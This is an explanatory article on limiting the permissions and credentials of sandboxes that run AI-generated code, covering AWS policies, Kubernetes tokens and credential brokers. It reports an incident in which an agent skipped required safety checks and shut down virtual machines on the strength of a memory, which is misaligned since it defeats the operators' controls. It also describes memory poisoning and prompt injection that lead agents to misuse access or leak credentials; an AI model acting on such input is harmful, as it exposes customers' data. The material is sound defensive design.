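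The role determines which tools the agent receives, which resources its sandbox can reach and which memory it can read or write. It also determines which credentials a broker may add to requests and which actions need approval. If a user's session has no tool for changing a shared setting, nobody can add one by persuading the model. A prompt instruction not to change the setting would be a weaker safeguard, because the model might misread it or follow hostile text instead.

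The caller's role must limit the sandbox's credentials and reachable resources as well as its tools, because code in a sandbox can often contact a service directly instead of using the tool meant for it. Microsoft reports that it closed a gap in which the agent could perform a blocked action through a different execution channel. Microsoft's account describes the design but includes no measurements of how well the roles withstand attack.

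### How shared memory can undo the rule

An agent whose memory is shared between users can defeat the purpose of the intersection rule even if every request complies with it. Suppose a user with few permissions tells the agent that a certain server is always safe to shut down, and the agent saves this as a general lesson. Later, an administrator asks the agent to fix a fault, and the agent reads the lesson and shuts the server down with the administrator's authority. The rule allows this because the administrator and the sandbox both have permission for the shutdown, but the first user has influenced an action that they had no right to perform.

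In one of Microsoft's own incidents, an agent's memory led it to take a wrong action without any attacker involved. The company had instructed the agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines and releasing their resources. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent found a memory of a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and it went ahead with the shutdown.

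Information can also pass from a session with more authority to one with less. In another incident, the agent found a credential in a customer's code repository and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. A reader whose session can search the same memory may obtain a secret that their own permissions would not let them see.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) connects confused deputies with information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions. Shared memory raises this problem because the agent's decision may depend on text from an earlier caller, so checking the current caller's permissions is not enough.

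The safest arrangement is to give each caller a separate memory, or to keep no memory between sessions. The reporting service can work without memory, since each question concerns one file and the harness deletes the sandbox afterwards. A team that investigates recurring faults would lose much of the benefit of a shared agent under either arrangement. It can instead label each memory with the authority of the person whose session produced it. An administrator's session would then ignore memories from users when deciding on a change, and a reader's session would not receive memories from administrators.

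Microsoft's roles partly follow this approach by limiting who can see and write each memory. Connectors, saved skills and other shared settings need the same care because they can let one caller influence another's session. Operators can still change shared settings that affect an administrator's session, so the administrator has to check the evidence for a proposed action before approving it.

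## Writing a policy that grants only what the task needs

An authorised caller can still end up running a hijacked or faulty program, so the role's policy should grant only what the task needs. Two sets make this precise. *G* contains the permissions that the policies grant to the sandbox (the set *S* in the intersection with the caller's permissions). *R* contains the permissions that the task requires. The excess permissions are

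*G* \ *R*

which means everything in *G* that is not in *R*. Under least privilege this set is empty. *R* \ *G* should be empty too, because a task that lacks a required permission fails. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications*, use the same definition to measure excess permissions in open-source software.

A policy is too broad if it allows actions the task never uses, such as deletion, or allows the right actions on more files or other resources than the task needs.

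### A policy for one chart

The reporting service works best with no role in the sandbox. But suppose its sales files have grown too large to copy into the sandbox, so the generated program has to read them from S3, AWS's storage service. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. When an employee of customer 17 asks about the August file, writing the policy for that run takes five steps.

1. List the inputs and outputs. The program reads one sales file and writes one chart, so *R* contains two permissions.
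2. Find the matching actions. In S3, `s3:GetObject` reads a file and `s3:PutObject` writes one.
3. Name the exact resources. The harness supplies the full name of the sales file and picks an unused name for the chart. The name has to be unused because `s3:PutObject` also overwrites existing files.
4. Add conditions. According to AWS, a statement with a condition takes effect only when the condition is true. Here, both permissions end ten minutes after the run starts.
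5. Leave out everything else.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOneSalesFile",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/customers/17/sales/2026-08.csv",
      "Condition": {"DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-07T09:40:00Z"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteOneChart",
      "Effect": "Allow",
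      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/customers/17/charts/run-4821.png",
      "Condition": {"DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-07T09:40:00Z"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

The program cannot list the bucket's contents, and it doesn't need to, because the harness passes it the file's name. It also cannot delete files, write to the sales folder or change the bucket's settings. The policy needs no deny rules for these actions, because AWS refuses any request that no rule allows.

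Some permissions are easy to miss because they depend on how the company stores its files. If it encrypts them with a key that it manages in AWS's key service, the program also needs `kms:Decrypt` on that key to read them and `kms:GenerateDataKey` to write an encrypted chart. Reading an older version of a file needs `s3:GetObjectVersion` instead of `s3:GetObject`. The operator should grant these permissions only on the specific key or file the program needs.

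AWS's AgentCore documentation gives an example of "properly scoped permissions" for a sandbox. The example allows the same two actions, but on every object in a bucket. That suits a bucket that holds only one task's data. In the reporting service, that policy would let the program read 19,999 sales files it doesn't need and overwrite all 20,000.

### What a wildcard changes

In a policy, an asterisk is a wildcard that matches any text. The table shows what happens when the operator puts one in the chart policy.

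| Change to the policy | Sales files the code can read | Sales files it can overwrite or delete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Allow reading of `customers/17/sales/*` | 500 | 0 |
| Allow reading and writing throughout the bucket | 20,000 | 20,000 (overwrite only) |
| Allow `s3:*` on the August file | 1 | 1 |
| Allow `s3:*` on `*` | 20,000, plus the files in the account's other buckets | The same files |

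A small error in a resource name can give a sandbox access to other customers' files. If customer 1's policy allows `customers/1/*`, it covers 500 files. Without the second slash, `customers/1*` also matches customers 10 to 19, for a total of 11 customers and 5,500 files. A test with customer 1's own files would pass under both versions.

A wildcard can also grant more permissions over time. `s3:*` covers every action S3 has at the time of the request, including any that AWS added after the policy was written. The ready-made policies that AWS maintains carry a similar risk. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recall that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added `s3:GetObject` to a policy for its support service that was meant to give access only to metadata.

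Wildcards usually cause less serious trouble in deny rules than in allow rules, because someone will soon complain if a deny rule blocks too much. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* includes an example rule that denies a user access to every bucket with "log" in its name. That rule would also block a bucket called "catalogue".

### How AWS combines policy layers

The chart policy changes with every run, and rewriting a role's policy 600 times a day would be awkward. AWS lets the harness pass the chart policy as a session policy instead, which limits one temporary use of a role. Customer 17's role keeps a stable policy covering all 500 of the customer's files, and each session policy narrows that access to one file and one chart.

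AWS has nine types of policy. The five rows below cover those that matter most to the reporting service.

| Layer | What it applies to | Can it grant access? | Use in the reporting service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role policy | One role | Yes | Read customer 17's 500 files and write to its charts folder |
| Session policy | One temporary use of a role | No | Read the August file and write one chart |
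| Permissions boundary | One role | No | Allow no actions outside storage |
| Organisation-wide limits | The roles or resources in chosen accounts | No | Stop sandbox roles from changing policies |
| Bucket policy | One bucket | Yes | Grant access to the harness |

Across an organisation, service control policies limit what an account's roles can do, and resource control policies limit what anyone can do to an account's resources.

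If the bucket policy grants the sandbox nothing, its permissions are

*G* = (*I* ∩ *P* ∩ *B* ∩ *O*) \ *D*

where *I* is what the role policy allows, *P* what the session policy allows, *B* what the boundary allows and *O* what the organisation-wide limits allow. *D* contains everything that an explicit deny in any layer covers. For the August chart, *I* includes reading 500 files and *P* includes reading one, so *G* includes reading one.

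Because *P*, *B* and *O* appear only in intersections, they can remove permissions but not add any. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example in which a session policy allows listing, reading and writing in one bucket. Even if the role policy also allows deletion, the program cannot delete files during that session. It also could not delete them if the session policy allowed deletion but the role policy did not.

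AWS (2025) describes the order of the checks for a request.

1. AWS looks for an explicit deny in every layer and refuses the request if it finds one.
2. It checks the organisation's limits on resources, then those on roles.
3. It checks the resource's own policy, such as a bucket policy. In some cases, an allow here settles the matter.
4. It checks the role policy.
5. It checks the permissions boundary, if the role has one.
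6. It checks the session policy, if the harness passed one.

If the role policy is missing, it grants the code nothing, but if the boundary or session policy is missing, AWS applies no such limit. A harness bug that dropped the session policy would give the program all 500 of customer 17's files, and the chart would still appear, so the bug could go unnoticed. The role should belong to one customer, even though the session policy is narrower, because with one role for all customers the same bug would expose 20,000 files.

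### When a bucket policy adds access

Within one AWS account, an allow in either the role policy or the bucket policy is usually enough to grant access. AWS describes the resulting permissions as the union of the two policies, so an operator who reads only the role policy can miss access that the bucket policy grants.

For the same reason, a bucket policy that names one user does not by itself block others whose own policies allow access, even though AWS describes such a policy as specifying that "only" that user can access the bucket.

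Suppose an administrator investigating a fault adds a rule to the bucket policy that allows reading all 20,000 files, while the harness still passes the session policy for the August chart. Whether the session policy still limits the program depends on how the bucket policy identifies the program.

| Whom the new rule allows | Sales files the program can read |
|---|---|
| The role | 1 |
| This particular session of the role | 20,000 |
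| Everyone, with a condition that the requester's role is this one | 20,000 |

In the first case, AWS adds the bucket's grant, *Q*, to the role policy before it applies the other layers:

*G* = ((*I* ∪ *Q*) ∩ *P* ∩ *B* ∩ *O*) \ *D*

In the second, the grant goes directly to the session, so it bypasses both the session policy and the boundary:

*G* = (((*I* ∩ *P* ∩ *B*) ∪ *Q*) ∩ *O*) \ *D*

According to AWS, the third case has the same effect, although a reader would expect it to work like the first. A session's full name includes a label that the harness chooses. If the harness always uses the same label, a rule meant for one session will also apply to every later run under that role.

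Organisation-wide limits and explicit denies still work in all three cases. The harness can protect the August run by adding a rule to the session policy that denies storage access to everything except the sales file and the chart. The company can also keep its customers' files in a different AWS account from the sandbox roles. The role's policy and the bucket's policy must both allow a request between accounts, so a mistake in the bucket policy alone does not grant access.

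Even within one account, roles and encryption keys differ from other resources because the role's trust policy or the key's policy must explicitly allow access, even if the requester's own policy already allows it.

### Permissions a sandbox should almost never hold

The size of *G* is a poor measure of risk because some permissions let their holder obtain others. The table lists the main kinds of such permissions to keep out of a sandbox's role, along with two other kinds that let hijacked code run other programs or hide what it did.

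| Kind of permission | Examples in AWS | What hijacked code could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing policies | `iam:PutRolePolicy`, `iam:AttachRolePolicy` | More permissions for its own role |
| Passing or assuming roles | `iam:PassRole`, `sts:AssumeRole` | The permissions of another role |
| Creating credentials | `iam:CreateAccessKey` | Access that outlasts the sandbox |
| Reading a general secret store | `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` on all secrets | Passwords and keys for other systems |
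| Changing or starting other programs | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`, `lambda:InvokeFunction` | Work done under those programs' roles |
| Stopping activity records | `cloudtrail:StopLogging` | Less chance of detection |

Drawing charts and most other data analysis require none of these. But a sandbox for testing infrastructure code may have to create roles, so it belongs in a separate account that contains nothing valuable. If generated code needs a single named secret, using a credential broker is safer than giving the code permission to read the secret.

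Explicitly denying these permissions is better than just leaving them out of a role's policy. A company can put the deny in an organisation-wide limit that covers every sandbox role, so that a later mistake in one role's policy cannot grant these permissions.

Developers do grant such permissions unnecessarily. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found permissions for privilege escalation in 93 of the applications they studied, but only 19 of those needed them. They also found permissions that could help an attacker evade detection, such as permission to stop activity records, in 12 applications, none of which needed them. They sorted permissions roughly, by keywords in their names. As written, their rules seem to place `iam:CreateAccessKey` under "other", although creating an access key is an obvious way for an attacker to keep access. An operator should therefore write the deny list by hand.

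### How much excess real policies contain

The fullest measurement of excess permissions in this area covers ordinary programs on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions under an execution role. Yeboah-Duako and Datta built PrivLess, a tool that analyses a program's source code without running it, and applied it to 1,293 functions in 789 open-source applications.

1. It traces which AWS operations the function can call, including calls through other parts of the program.
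2. It looks up the permissions that each operation needs. The lookup table combines six kinds of evidence, and AWS's own reference list is among those with the most weight.
3. It drops any permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application works. It adds back some granted permissions that the analysis may have missed, such as those for operations that a library performs.
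4. It compares the result, *R*, with the permissions in the developer's policy, *G*.

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications (47.7%). One was a task manager with five functions that used the same database table. A single policy gave every function six permissions, but each needed only one. The function that listed tasks needed only to scan the table, but it could also change and delete records. An attacker who took control of it through a malicious package could have erased everyone's tasks.

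The paper's averages are less reliable. Its introduction gives an average of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required per application, but its results section gives 683.37 and 2.40 without explaining the difference. Neither pair of averages describes a typical application, because the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions held about 98% of all granted permissions. Even the median application, though, had nine permissions and required only one.

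According to the introduction, applications with a separate policy for each function had 3.60 times as many permissions as they required, while those with one global policy had 95.94 times as many. The results section instead gives the average number of permissions granted, which was 23 with separate policies and 739 with a global one. But only 52 applications used separate policies, compared with 699 that used a global one. Developers who write separate policies may also be more careful in other ways, so the choice of policy may not explain the whole gap.

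Sharing a role creates excess even when every permission on it is useful to some task. If tasks 1 and 2 share a role, the granted set *G* has to include *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂, the permissions that either task needs, so task 1 also receives whatever only task 2 needs. In one of the paper's case studies, a starter template with the same structure as the task manager, five functions hold 30 permissions between them and need five. Five of the 25 excess permissions come from an action that no function uses. The other 20 come from actions that only one function needs, so deleting unused actions from the shared policy would leave them in place.

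The same thing would happen if the reporting service let its chart sandboxes share a role with the billing job. In another case study, a restaurant-ordering application granted each of its 11 functions all 47 actions of a deployment service that none of them called. Those grants made up 517 of the application's 570 permissions.

These applications were not AI sandboxes, so the rates don't show how common excess is in sandbox roles. The sample included only applications built with one deployment framework and published on GitHub in projects with at least ten stars, and some were templates rather than working products. PrivLess can also miss calls a program makes indirectly, which would make the excess look larger than it is, while the permissions it adds back make the excess look smaller.

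The counts also leave out part of the danger because they cover only actions. The paper reports broad resource names separately, and about 80% of the applications had a wildcard in a resource name. In the reporting service, a policy that allows `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject` on the whole bucket would grant no unneeded actions but would still expose 20,000 files.

### Finding the required permissions for generated code

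The developers of those applications could at least read the code before writing its policy, but a sandbox operator usually has to write the policy before the code exists. Of the three main ways to work out *R*, two suit generated code poorly.

Static analysis, the method behind PrivLess, could in principle examine each program after the model writes it and before the sandbox runs it. PrivLess took an average of 193.6 seconds per application, which is a long time to wait for a chart, although a simpler analyser might be faster. The more serious problem is that the method infers what the task needs from the code. Yeboah-Duako and Datta explicitly exclude malicious developers from their study, but prompt injection can lead the model to write a program that reads every customer's files. An accurate analysis would then list all those files as required. Static analysis can still flag programs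 for inspection when they refer to files outside their task.

Log mining derives *R* from past requests. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security*, call a permission "dormant" if an identity has it but never uses it. They studied six to 12 months of cloud activity and calculated new access groups that removed as many dormant permissions as possible while preserving users' access to every data store they had used. They then required access to be allowed by both the old and new policies, so the new ones, like a permissions boundary, could only narrow access.

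Basing a policy on past access logs works reasonably well for employees, whose work changes slowly. In the reporting service, 600 programs a day would make about 108,000 reads in 180 days, enough to read each of the 20,000 files more than five times. A policy based on those logs would allow access to nearly all the files because the service as a whole needs them, even though no single run does. If an earlier program was hijacked, its requests would also count as normal use. The policy could also leave out a legitimate request that happens once a year, since it may not appear in six months of logs. Logs are better for finding actions that no run uses, and unused-access tools help with that after launch.

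The better method for generated code is a task contract, a list of the task's inputs and outputs that the harness writes before the model writes any code. If *X* is the set of input files and *Y* the set of output files, then

*R* = {read *x* : *x* ∈ *X*} ∪ {write *y* : *y* ∈ *Y*}

plus any supporting permissions, such as decryption. The August chart has one input and one output. If the employee asks for a comparison of 12 monthly files, the contract has 12 inputs and one output, and the harness adds 11 read permissions. *R* no longer depends on which program the model writes, so a hijacked program gets the same permissions as a correct one.

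| Method | Where *R* comes from | When it grants too little | When it grants too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program's code | A library hides a request from the analyser | The code asks for more than the task needs |
| Log mining | Past requests | A legitimate request is too rare to appear in the logs | Earlier programs had different tasks or were hijacked |
| Task contract | Declared inputs and outputs | The contract omits an input | The contract is vague |

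Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends starting an agent with no permissions, explicitly enabling each one, and, where possible, limiting each to the duration of a specific task. Separate Microsoft advice from July 2026 recommends roles for the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, with different roles for reading and writing. Neither document tests how well the advice works.

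If the model writes the contract, text in a sales file may influence what it requests. The harness should therefore build the contract from the employee's login and choice of file before the model reads the file.

A contract can also omit a permission the task needs. Suppose the employee asks for sales in euros, but the contract leaves out the table of exchange rates the program needs. The storage service refuses the request for the table, and no chart appears. The harness should then check the request against a short list of shared reference files, or ask the employee. If it instead read the error message, added the missing permission and tried again, a hijacked program could obtain any file by requesting it and being refused.

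A vague contract causes the opposite problem. One that says "customer 17's data" grants 500 files when the task needs one. Broad access may start as a convenience and then grow. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first use only involves reading. When they later want the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add broad write access instead of redesigning the role. If the reporting service's customers want it to correct errors in sales files, that should be a new task with its own contract, and the program should write the correction to a new file to preserve the original.

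AWS limits the size of a policy, so if a task needs 300 files, the harness may not be able to name each one. It can instead copy the files into a folder created for that run and grant read access to everything in the folder. This policy uses a wildcard but grants no excess permission, because the folder contains only the task's inputs.

A policy is hardest to write for a task whose inputs nobody knows in advance, such as finding which of a customer's files mention a faulty product. The harness can split such a task into two runs. The first program searches an index of product names and returns a list of matching files, without access to the files themselves. The harness checks that every listed file belongs to the customer and that the list is not implausibly long, then writes a policy that lets a second program read only those files. If the first program is hijacked, it can still list the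 wrong files, but the harness's check prevents the second program from reading another customer's files.

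## How credentials reach the sandbox and how long they work

The policy for the August chart takes effect only when the generated program presents a credential that AWS issued under it. How the credential reaches the sandbox determines which processes can read it, and its lifetime determines how long a stolen copy works. Operators who want no identity in the sandbox also need to know the delivery channels, because credentials can arrive even if nobody chose to supply them.

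### The metadata service

Cloud platforms usually supply a role's credentials through the metadata service.

1. The storage library sends a web request to a fixed local address that outside machines cannot reach.
2. Software on the host recognises the sandbox by the connection the request arrives on and looks up its role.
3. The service returns temporary credentials. On AWS these are an access key, a secret key and a session token, with an expiry time.
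4. The library signs its storage requests with the secret key and fetches new credentials before the old ones expire.

The service identifies only the machine, so any process that can connect to the address can obtain the credentials, whatever user account it runs under. AWS's ordinary virtual servers offer a stricter version, in which a program must first fetch a session token and then present it with each request. This helps against an outsider who can only trick a web server into fetching an address, but not against code in the sandbox, which can complete both steps.

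The metadata service also returns credentials with all of the role's permissions, so the harness cannot attach the session policy for the August chart. A program in a sandbox with customer 17's role could read all 500 of that customer's files. To apply the session policy, the harness has to request the credentials itself and pass them into a sandbox that has no role.

Attaching no role is the surest way to close this channel. Some platforms also let the operator block the metadata service's address with a rule enforced outside the sandbox, as GKE's default network policy does. A firewall rule inside the sandbox is weaker, because code with administrator rights can remove it. In Kubernetes, containers in a Pod share one network address, so a network policy that blocks the metadata service for the generated code also blocks it for a harness in the same Pod.

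### Environment variables and mounted files

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. The harness or the person who wrote the container's configuration sets them. A program normally passes its variables to every program it starts, so a key meant for the harness can reach generated code several steps later. On Linux, other processes under the same user account can usually read the variables too, and some error reports write them all to a log.

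The harness can keep a key from the generated program by starting the program with an explicit list of environment variables instead of a copy of the harness's own variables. In Azure SRE Agent, for example, Microsoft starts a new process for each tool call and forwards only declared variables. The key has to stay out of the sandbox entirely if another process there would otherwise hold it under the same user account.

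Microsoft describes its design in two ways. In one part of the description, the tool process receives a short-lived token, which hostile code in the process could copy. In another, a proxy adds the token so that tool code never handles it, which would prevent the copying. Microsoft's claim that the design makes credential theft "structurally impossible" is too strong if the first description is accurate.

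A mounted file is one that the platform or the harness places in the sandbox's file system from outside. File permissions keep the generated code from reading it only if that code runs under a different user account and without administrator rights. Files suit short-lived credentials better than variables do, because the platform can replace a file's contents while a program is running. To remove a mounted credential, the operator should delete the mount from the configuration and start a new sandbox, because deleting the file from inside does not remove the credential from a process that has already read it.

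### Projected Kubernetes tokens

Kubernetes delivers a service account's token as a file that it keeps renewing. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the cluster's control software adds a folder to each new Pod and mounts it in every container. This folder, a "projected volume", combines the token, the cluster's certificates and the name of the Pod's namespace (its part of the cluster). The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine, obtains the Pod's token, writes it to the folder and requests a replacement once 80% of the token's lifetime has passed.

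If all the containers run under the same user account, only that account can read the token file, according to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*. This protects a sandbox very little, because the generated code usually runs under that account too.

Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false removes the automatic token. If a harness in the same Pod needs access to the cluster, the operator can define the token folder by hand and mount it only in the harness's container. The setting does not remove a token that the Pod's configuration requests explicitly. It also does not remove the older, non-expiring tokens stored as Kubernetes Secrets, which administrators can still create. An operator who wants no token in the sandbox should therefore also check which volumes the Pod mounts.

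### Login files from a developer's machine

A developer's own computer holds credentials before the coding agent starts. The developer's tools have saved them over time as SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud logins and `.env` files with API tokens. Any program running under the developer's account can read them. They enter a sandbox when the developer mounts the whole home folder or copies in a project that contains a `.env` file.

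NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project folder and enforcing the block in the operating system. A rule in the agent's software may cover its file-reading tool but not the programs the agent starts. The project folder also needs checking because it often contains `.env` files. Mounting a clean copy of the project and leaving out the home folder is safest. NVIDIA also advises managing how long sandboxes live so that secrets do not accumulate.

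Saved logins can last much longer than a sandbox needs. AWS says developer sessions through its IAM Identity Center last one hour by default, and an administrator can extend them to 12 hours. SSH keys typically have no expiry date.

### Attestation

A program needs some credential to prove its identity to a secrets manager, so the manager alone does not solve the delivery problem. Attestation removes the need for that first secret. The platform confirms which sandbox is making the request, and an issuer returns a short-lived credential for it.

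SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities. With SPIRE, a widely used implementation, a sandbox for customer 17 could get its identity as follows.

1. An administrator registers a rule: Pods that use the service account `customer-17` receive the name `spiffe://example.com/reports/customer-17`.
2. A trusted helper on each machine proves to the SPIRE server which machine it runs on, for example with a document that the cloud platform has signed.
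3. A program in the sandbox connects to the helper through a local socket, without a password or key.
4. The helper finds out from the operating system which process has connected, and from Kubernetes which Pod that process belongs to.
5. If the Pod matches the rule, the program receives a short-lived identity document. This is either a certificate with its private key or a signed token for a named service.
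6. The receiving service checks the signature and the name, then applies its own policy.

Kubernetes tokens follow a similar pattern, except that the kubelet requests them for the Pod. In the design document for these tokens, *KEP-1205*, the requester specifies the intended audience, the duration and the Pod.

Attestation establishes where a request comes from, but not whether the code behind it is safe. The helper must also be able to tell programs apart. If the harness and the generated code share a Pod and the rule checks only the service account, both get the same identity. For a microVM, a helper on the host can usually identify only the whole VM, because it cannot inspect the processes inside.

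### What a thief can do with a copied token

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. With AWS's temporary credentials, the program signs each request with a secret key but never sends the key, so intercepting a request doesn't reveal it. But hostile code in the sandbox can copy both the key and the session token and use them elsewhere, unless a policy restricts where requests may come from.

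Audience restriction limits which services should accept a token. The issuer names the intended service in the token, and other services should reject it. Without this restriction, an attacker who controls an exchange-rate service could take a token the sandbox sends there and reuse it at a storage service. The restriction prevents this only if the storage service checks the audience field.

Two internet standards tie a token to a private key. Under RFC 8705 (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), the token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the client must prove that it holds the matching private key when it opens the encrypted connection. RFC 9449 (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require a certificate. The client signs a short proof for each request, which covers the web address, the type of request and the token.

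Either standard makes a token useless without its key, so the protection depends on where the key is.

| Theft | Audience restriction | Token tied to a key in a readable file | Token tied to a key that cannot be copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider finds the token in a log and uses it at the intended service | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A service that receives the token presents it to another service | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
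| Hostile code sends an outsider every file it can read | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Hostile code uses the token inside the sandbox | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A key has to be kept in a security chip, or in a separate program that signs on request, to prevent code in the sandbox from copying it. Even then, hostile code can have RFC 9449 proofs signed in advance for an outsider to use later. The receiving service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value that the service has just issued.

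Kubernetes is testing Pod certificates, which could serve as the certificates in RFC 8705. But the kubelet writes each private key to a file in the Pod, so the key has the weakness described in the table's third column.

Kubernetes calls its tokens "bound" because each is valid only while its Pod exists. They are still bearer tokens, so a copy works from another machine that can reach the cluster until the token expires or Kubernetes revokes it.

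### How expiry limits a theft

If a token has lifetime *L* and a thief copies it when its age is *a*, the copy works for another

*L* − *a*

If a thief copies a one-hour token ten minutes after it is issued, it will work outside the sandbox for another 50 minutes, whereas a 15-minute token will work for at most 15 minutes, even if the thief copies it immediately.

This assumes that the thief has only the copy. Hostile code still running in the sandbox can keep requesting new tokens from the metadata service, or reading each new one the kubelet writes. If the code runs for a time *T* and copies a fresh token at the last moment, the thief has access for up to

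*T* + *L*

| Sandbox | Total access with one-hour tokens | Total access with 15-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chart program, 20 seconds | 1 hour 20 seconds | 15 minutes 20 seconds |
| Coding agent, 8 hours | 9 hours | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Shorter-lived tokens cut the chart program's exposure by about 75% but the coding agent's by only about 8%. For the coding agent, ending the sandbox sooner or narrowing its policy helps more. The harness can give the chart program one credential and no way to renew it, which removes *T* from the sum.

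### Minimum and default lifetimes

Operators cannot make token lifetimes as short as they like. The table lists the limits given in the providers' documentation. AWS's *API Operations* and *durationSeconds* give the figures for AWS roles, and Microsoft's *configurable token lifetimes* gives most of those for Azure.

| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role, when a program requests it | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role |
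| Azure access token | 10 minutes | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | Just under 24 hours |
| Azure managed identity | Not adjustable | About 1 hour | Not adjustable |
| Kubernetes token that a Pod's configuration requests | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Set by the administrator |
| Kubernetes token that the cluster mounts automatically | Not adjustable for each Pod | Up to 1 year | 1 year |

Operators cannot shorten the lifetime of tokens for an Azure managed identity, whose credentials Azure handles for the customer. These tokens matter most for a sandbox because a managed identity is the nearest Azure equivalent of an execution role. Similarly, according to AWS's *Update settings for a role*, a role's maximum session length does not apply when an AWS service assumes the role, which is how AgentCore obtains credentials for a sandbox.

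In the reporting service, the harness runs under one role and uses it to assume customer 17's role. AWS calls this role chaining and limits the resulting session to one hour. The harness should request the minimum of 15 minutes. A condition in the chart policy further limits access to the first ten minutes. The credential stays valid for the remaining five minutes, but the storage service rejects requests made with it. Such conditions are useful for limiting access to less than a provider's minimum session length.

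Azure can also issue tokens that last up to 28 hours if both the program and the receiving service support Continuous Access Evaluation. The service then rejects the token soon after an event such as an account being disabled. This works well when somebody notices the theft, but until then the thief can use the token for up to 28 hours.

Kubernetes' automatic token can last up to a year, which is easy to miss because *Managing Service Accounts* gives the default as one hour. The kubelet requests about an hour, but a setting in the cluster's central server extends the token's lifetime. According to Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*, this setting is on by default and eases the move from older tokens. It also overrides the administrator's own maximum. A sample token in the documentation expires exactly 365 days after issue.

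The extended lifetime does limited damage because the cluster rejects the token soon after the Pod is deleted, and outside services should reject its audience. But a long-running Pod can leak a token that works for months, and deleting the Pod is the only way Kubernetes offers to cancel that specific token. The security company Tenable recommends turning the extension off. An operator should first check that older programs reload the token file, because those that don't will fail when the token expires.

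In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) describe a service that issues a credential for each approved action. They report a much shorter lifetime of 60 seconds for its Kubernetes tokens, which conflicts with Kubernetes' documented minimum of ten minutes for projected tokens. He and Yu request their tokens directly from the cluster, but *Kubernetes service account tokens*, a guide on a personal website, reports that direct requests have the same minimum.

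The 60-second figure is therefore probably wrong for a standard cluster, although He and Yu report tests on a live one. They may have confused it with the 60 seconds that Kubernetes waits after a Pod's scheduled deletion before revoking its token. The 900-second minimum they give for AWS is correct. Operators should plan for ten minutes on Kubernetes and check the expiry time in a token from their own cluster.

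Specialised identity providers have minimums too. Okta, which sells identity services, allows nothing below five minutes, even for AI agents.

### Refresh tokens

A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so that a person doesn't have to sign in every hour. Saved logins on a developer's machine often include one.

If a sandbox holds a refresh token beside a 15-minute access token, the short lifetime gives almost no protection. An outsider who copies both can keep obtaining access tokens after the operator has deleted the sandbox. Interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax calls such a refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name". Microsoft's refresh tokens expire after 90 days without use but otherwise last until someone revokes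 them, so a thief who uses one every few weeks can keep access indefinitely.

The harness should keep the refresh token and pass the sandbox only the access token. It should also keep any other credential that code outside the sandbox could exchange for new ones, including the blueprint credential in Entra and a long-lived AWS access key. If a task outlasts its access token, the harness can check that the task is still running as expected before supplying another.

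## Letting the code use a credential it cannot read

Even a short-lived credential works for a thief until it expires. An operator can avoid this by giving the credential to a broker outside the sandbox. The broker adds it to approved requests. The reporting service rarely needs a broker for its own files, because the harness can copy a sales file into the sandbox or issue a credential that covers only that file. Brokers are more useful for other companies' services, many of which accept an API key, a long string that identifies the customer's account. The key often has no expiry date and may allow everything the account can do.

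Outsiders use exposed keys quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys in public registries, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first 100 images, the median AWS key was first used 51 seconds after publication. The bots that used the keys had to search for them, whereas hostile code in a sandbox can send a key directly to an attacker.

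### One brokered request

Suppose an employee of customer 17 asks for the August chart in euros, and the company buys exchange rates from an outside service that requires an API key. Before the run, the harness notifies the broker that this sandbox may fetch the August rates.

1. The generated program asks the rate service for the August rates. In place of the API key it puts a placeholder, which the rate service would reject.
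2. A network rule outside the sandbox sends the request to the broker.
3. The broker identifies the sandbox from the connection and looks up the rules for this run. It ignores any name that the code gives for itself.
4. It checks the destination and the operation, which here means reading the August rates from the rate service's address.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
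6. It checks that the reply does not contain the key, then returns the rates to the program.

If a check fails, the broker refuses the request without using the key. A hijacked program can still fetch the August rates, but it has no key to send to anyone.

Most services accept only encrypted connections, and a broker cannot read or change an encrypted request that it only forwards. The sandbox's connection therefore has to end at the broker, which opens a second connection to the service. The operator can install a certificate in the sandbox so that ordinary tools trust the broker as if it were the service, or the code can send its requests directly to the broker.

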